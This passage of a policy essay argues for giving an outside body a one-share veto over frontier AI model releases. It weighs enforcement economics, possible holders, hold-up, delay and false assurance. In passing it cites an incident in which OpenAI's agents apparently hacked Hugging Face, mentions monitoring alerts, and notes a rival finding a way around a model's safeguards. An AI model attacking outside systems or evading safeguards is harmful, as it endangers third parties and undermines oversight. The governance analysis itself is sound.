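OpenAI has already adopted much of the clause's first sentence as policy. It now requires monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in training or evaluation. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Putting such rules in a charter would stop later management from quietly dropping them. The clause's 72-hour period matches the one in the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that Sexton describes, for auditors to report an imminent catastrophic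 risk to the Commerce Secretary. But the reporting duty would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because a company has to notice an attack before it can report it.

### What a developer gains by ignoring the veto

Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $5 billion a month after costs. The holder refuses consent, but the developer launches anyway, a month before it could have launched with consent, and so gains $5 billion. The table compares that gain with three possible consequences.

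| Consequence | Cost to the developer | Gain that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Damages of $300,000 | $300,000 | $4,999,700,000 |
| Damages of $1 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| An injunction before the launch | The whole month's earnings | Nothing |

The smallest sum is the larger of the two consent fees used for comparison in Fletcher's case. At $5 billion a month, the developer would earn that fee in under three minutes and $1 billion in six days.

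Damages also depend on the holder winning. If the developer thinks it has a 50% chance of losing in court, the damages needed to cancel its gain are:

$5 billion ÷ 0.5 = $10 billion

The result depends heavily on the first assumption. If the new model mostly replaced an older one, a month's head start might add only $500 million, and damages of $1 billion would be enough to deter the developer if they were certain to be awarded. But a court is unlikely to award a charity that much, because the charity has lost no money.

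An injunction removes the developer's whole gain, but only if a judge grants it before the launch. If the developer sees an 80% chance of that, trying to launch is still worth $1 billion on average (20% of $5 billion), because a failed attempt costs little more than lawyers' fees.

Item 9 therefore adds a six-month wait after any unapproved launch. If the next model would earn even $1 billion a month, the wait costs $6 billion, which is more than the developer gained. Although the first launch may take only minutes, the holder has months to ask a court to enforce the wait. The judge might refuse if the wait looked like a punishment, so the clause should state a practical purpose, such as letting the tester find out how the breach happened.

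Schuett and colleagues wrote that the worst legal consequence of defying an outside board would be contractual liability. That understates the risk where a court can forbid a launch, since managers who disobey the court's order can be punished for contempt. They also list pressures outside the courts, including publication of the decision, resignations in protest and employees' threats to leave. But a veto holder who resigns can no longer block a launch. After Axon, which makes police equipment, announced plans for drones with tasers without consulting its ethics board, nine of the board's eleven members resigned and it effectively ceased to operate.

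### Who should hold the share

The table compares five possible holders.

| Holder | Expertise | Conflicts | Confidentiality | Bargaining power | Best time to get the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small safety-minded investor | Has to hire it | Loses money by refusing | Few people, but little security | Weak | Early round |
| Foundation | Can build it | Few, if it owns almost no shares | Good, if well funded | Depends on founders or regulators | Restructuring |
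| Rival or cloud partner | Excellent | Severe | Would see a competitor's secrets | Strong | Any large financing |
| Outside evaluator | Excellent | Needs work and access from developers | Used to handling unreleased models | Weak without help from the law | IPO or new legislation |
| The state | Uneven | Political | Can handle classified evidence | Very strong | Restructuring or new legislation |

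A small investor can get good terms only if the founders need its money or want to be bound. In an online discussion headed *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, one of Anthropic's early backers wrote that the company would certainly have raised an equivalent amount without safety-minded investors, perhaps at a better valuation. Founders with other offers can turn down an investor who asks for a veto. But the backer's comment is one person's view of one unusually attractive company, and a less popular startup might have agreed to a veto.

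A foundation can be free of the investor's financial conflict. Variant points to the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, where a foundation has about 77% of the votes with 28% of the equity. A release veto would need only one share. OpenAI's foundation has a much larger financial stake, but it is adding expertise. Stokel-Walker reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

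Founders also have to decide who can replace the foundation's directors. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it gave an independent board authority to protect the brand's social mission. Variant recounts that the veto's wording survived for 25 years, until a new parent company removed the independent directors in late 2025. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) argue that an outside body must control its own membership and have funding the company can't take back. They sit on the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts, so they have a stake in the model they recommend, but their advice fits what happened at Ben & Jerry's. Meta has funded that board several years in advance through a trust, and a developer could fund a foundation the same way.

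The clause should bar rivals and cloud partners from holding the share but let them send evidence to the holder. They would understand the evidence best, and partners already have strong contractual positions, which FTC staff found can include exclusivity rights. But the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 shows why letting them hold the share would be a problem. Sexton writes that the government acted after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials. According to a Wall Street Journal headline he cites, the crackdown came from talks between officials and the chief executive of Amazon, which is Anthropic's cloud partner and also sells its own models. The warning may have been correct and well meant, but outsiders could not easily tell.

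Outside evaluators have the right skills but depend on developers for access. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood to analyse the Hugging Face attack, but only the events of 7–13 July. The message board had already started in May. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers able to evaluate the strongest systems work for the companies that build them, and that auditors need those companies' data and computing power. Sexton worries that auditors who rely on developers for fees could become rubber stamps.

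An evaluator would therefore do better as the tester in item 3 than as the holder. It would report whether a model reached a threshold, which is a narrower question than whether the developer should launch it. The developer could pay the evaluator's fees into a fund in advance. A law could also improve the evaluator's bargaining position. Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies certify developers that opt in, and that certified developers get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A developer that wanted this protection would have a reason to accept the evaluator's conditions.

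The state has the most bargaining power, can read classified intelligence about threats and, unlike any private holder, can bind every developer by law. But De Mooy counts nineteen days that summer when Anthropic's strongest models were shut down, and Sexton notes that the government lifted the restrictions without explaining its decision or what had made the model safe. The federal centre that tests AI models has a budget of only $15 million. *The Socialist Temptation of Sam Altman*, an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, warns that politicians with a stake in AI companies would interfere in controversial decisions, as they did at Renault in France and at Granite City. The piece is mainly about share ownership, but a veto with no stated grounds would invite the same interference.

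The heads of the AI companies now largely accept some state role but disagree about its form. Amodei wants a federal agency that can block unsafe models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a standards body that the industry funds and the government oversees. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, the body would begin with voluntary reviews of up to 30 days, and models might later have to pass review before release. Either plan would also cover a developer's rivals, but the developer can bind itself before either is adopted.

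Of these holders, a foundation that has one share and relies on an independent tester has the fewest conflicts of interest. Its main difficulty is getting the share. Variant admits that each such control can make a company harder to finance, and suggests that founders write the control in early but schedule it to take effect later, for example when the company reaches a capability threshold or goes public. Later investors would then know about it when they buy their shares. A restructuring is a second opportunity to add the veto, particularly if a regulator has to approve the restructuring, as happened at OpenAI. An IPO is a third, because the developer can add the veto before public investors buy. OpenAI has not yet listed and could still do this.

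### Hold-up, delay and false assurance

Developers will worry that the holder could withhold consent to gain money or power, as Basho's investor did. Item 6 forbids the holder from accepting anything in exchange for its consent, and the holder has no loan or board seat to use as extra pressure.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, argue that sincere guardians may do too much and defeat their own purpose. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's independent directors announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licence. Unilever lost billions in market value, and in 2022 it gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, the opposite of what the directors had wanted. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's firing of Sam Altman, after which some of its most safety-minded researchers left to start competitors. They favour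 a "kill switch" that would let a supermajority of investors remove the guardians.

Their evidence comes from only three companies, and neither of the two failures involved refusing a product launch. They also say the OpenAI directors apparently acted partly for safety reasons, but the independent review that Stokel-Walker cites blamed a breakdown in trust. Refusing one model for 90 days, for a listed reason, gives staff much less cause to leave than removing a chief executive.

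But a holder can still become incompetent or corrupt, and item 10 as drafted would make the holder impossible to remove. An ordinary kill switch would make removal too easy, because investors would be most tempted to use it just after a justified refusal. An exception to item 10 could let a supermajority transfer the share to another body that met the same independence tests. The transfer would take effect a year later and leave existing refusals in force.

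The cost of delay is easier to calculate. A 30-day review followed by a 90-day refusal takes about four months, which costs the developer $20 billion on the earlier assumption, while its rivals keep releasing models. Part of that wait may already be unavoidable. De Mooy describes a June 2026 executive order that calls for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, and the holder could do its review at the same time. Models below every threshold would skip the holder's review.

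The objection is stronger when a rival has already released an equally dangerous model. A refusal might then cost the developer billions and protect almost nobody. The test in Item 6 is whether the release would *add* a serious risk, so the holder could consent in this case. OpenAI's framework lets the company make a similar adjustment itself. Leaving that judgment to someone who doesn't profit from the launch is safer, because a developer can nearly always find a rival to cite.

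A law that covered every developer would remove most of the competitive disadvantage, but people distrust companies that ask for such a law. Holger Mueller, an analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE, suspected that Amodei wanted to freeze the market with Anthropic at the top. That suspicion would be harder to sustain against a developer that had already accepted a veto over its own models.

False assurance is the hardest of these problems to solve by drafting. Customers may treat the holder's consent as proof that a model is safe, but the tester can miss a danger and the holder sees only covered models. Sexton says that calling a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact". Schuett and colleagues warn that a company's own teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on an outside board.

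Publishing each decision would help, as long as the holder explained which dangers the tester had checked and which it had not. Yoshino and Lemos argue that published decisions also let outsiders criticise an oversight body and judge whether the company has captured it. If a holder consented to ten covered releases in a row, outsiders would need to read its reasons to begin to tell whether the developer had fixed every problem before asking or the holder was approving whatever it received.
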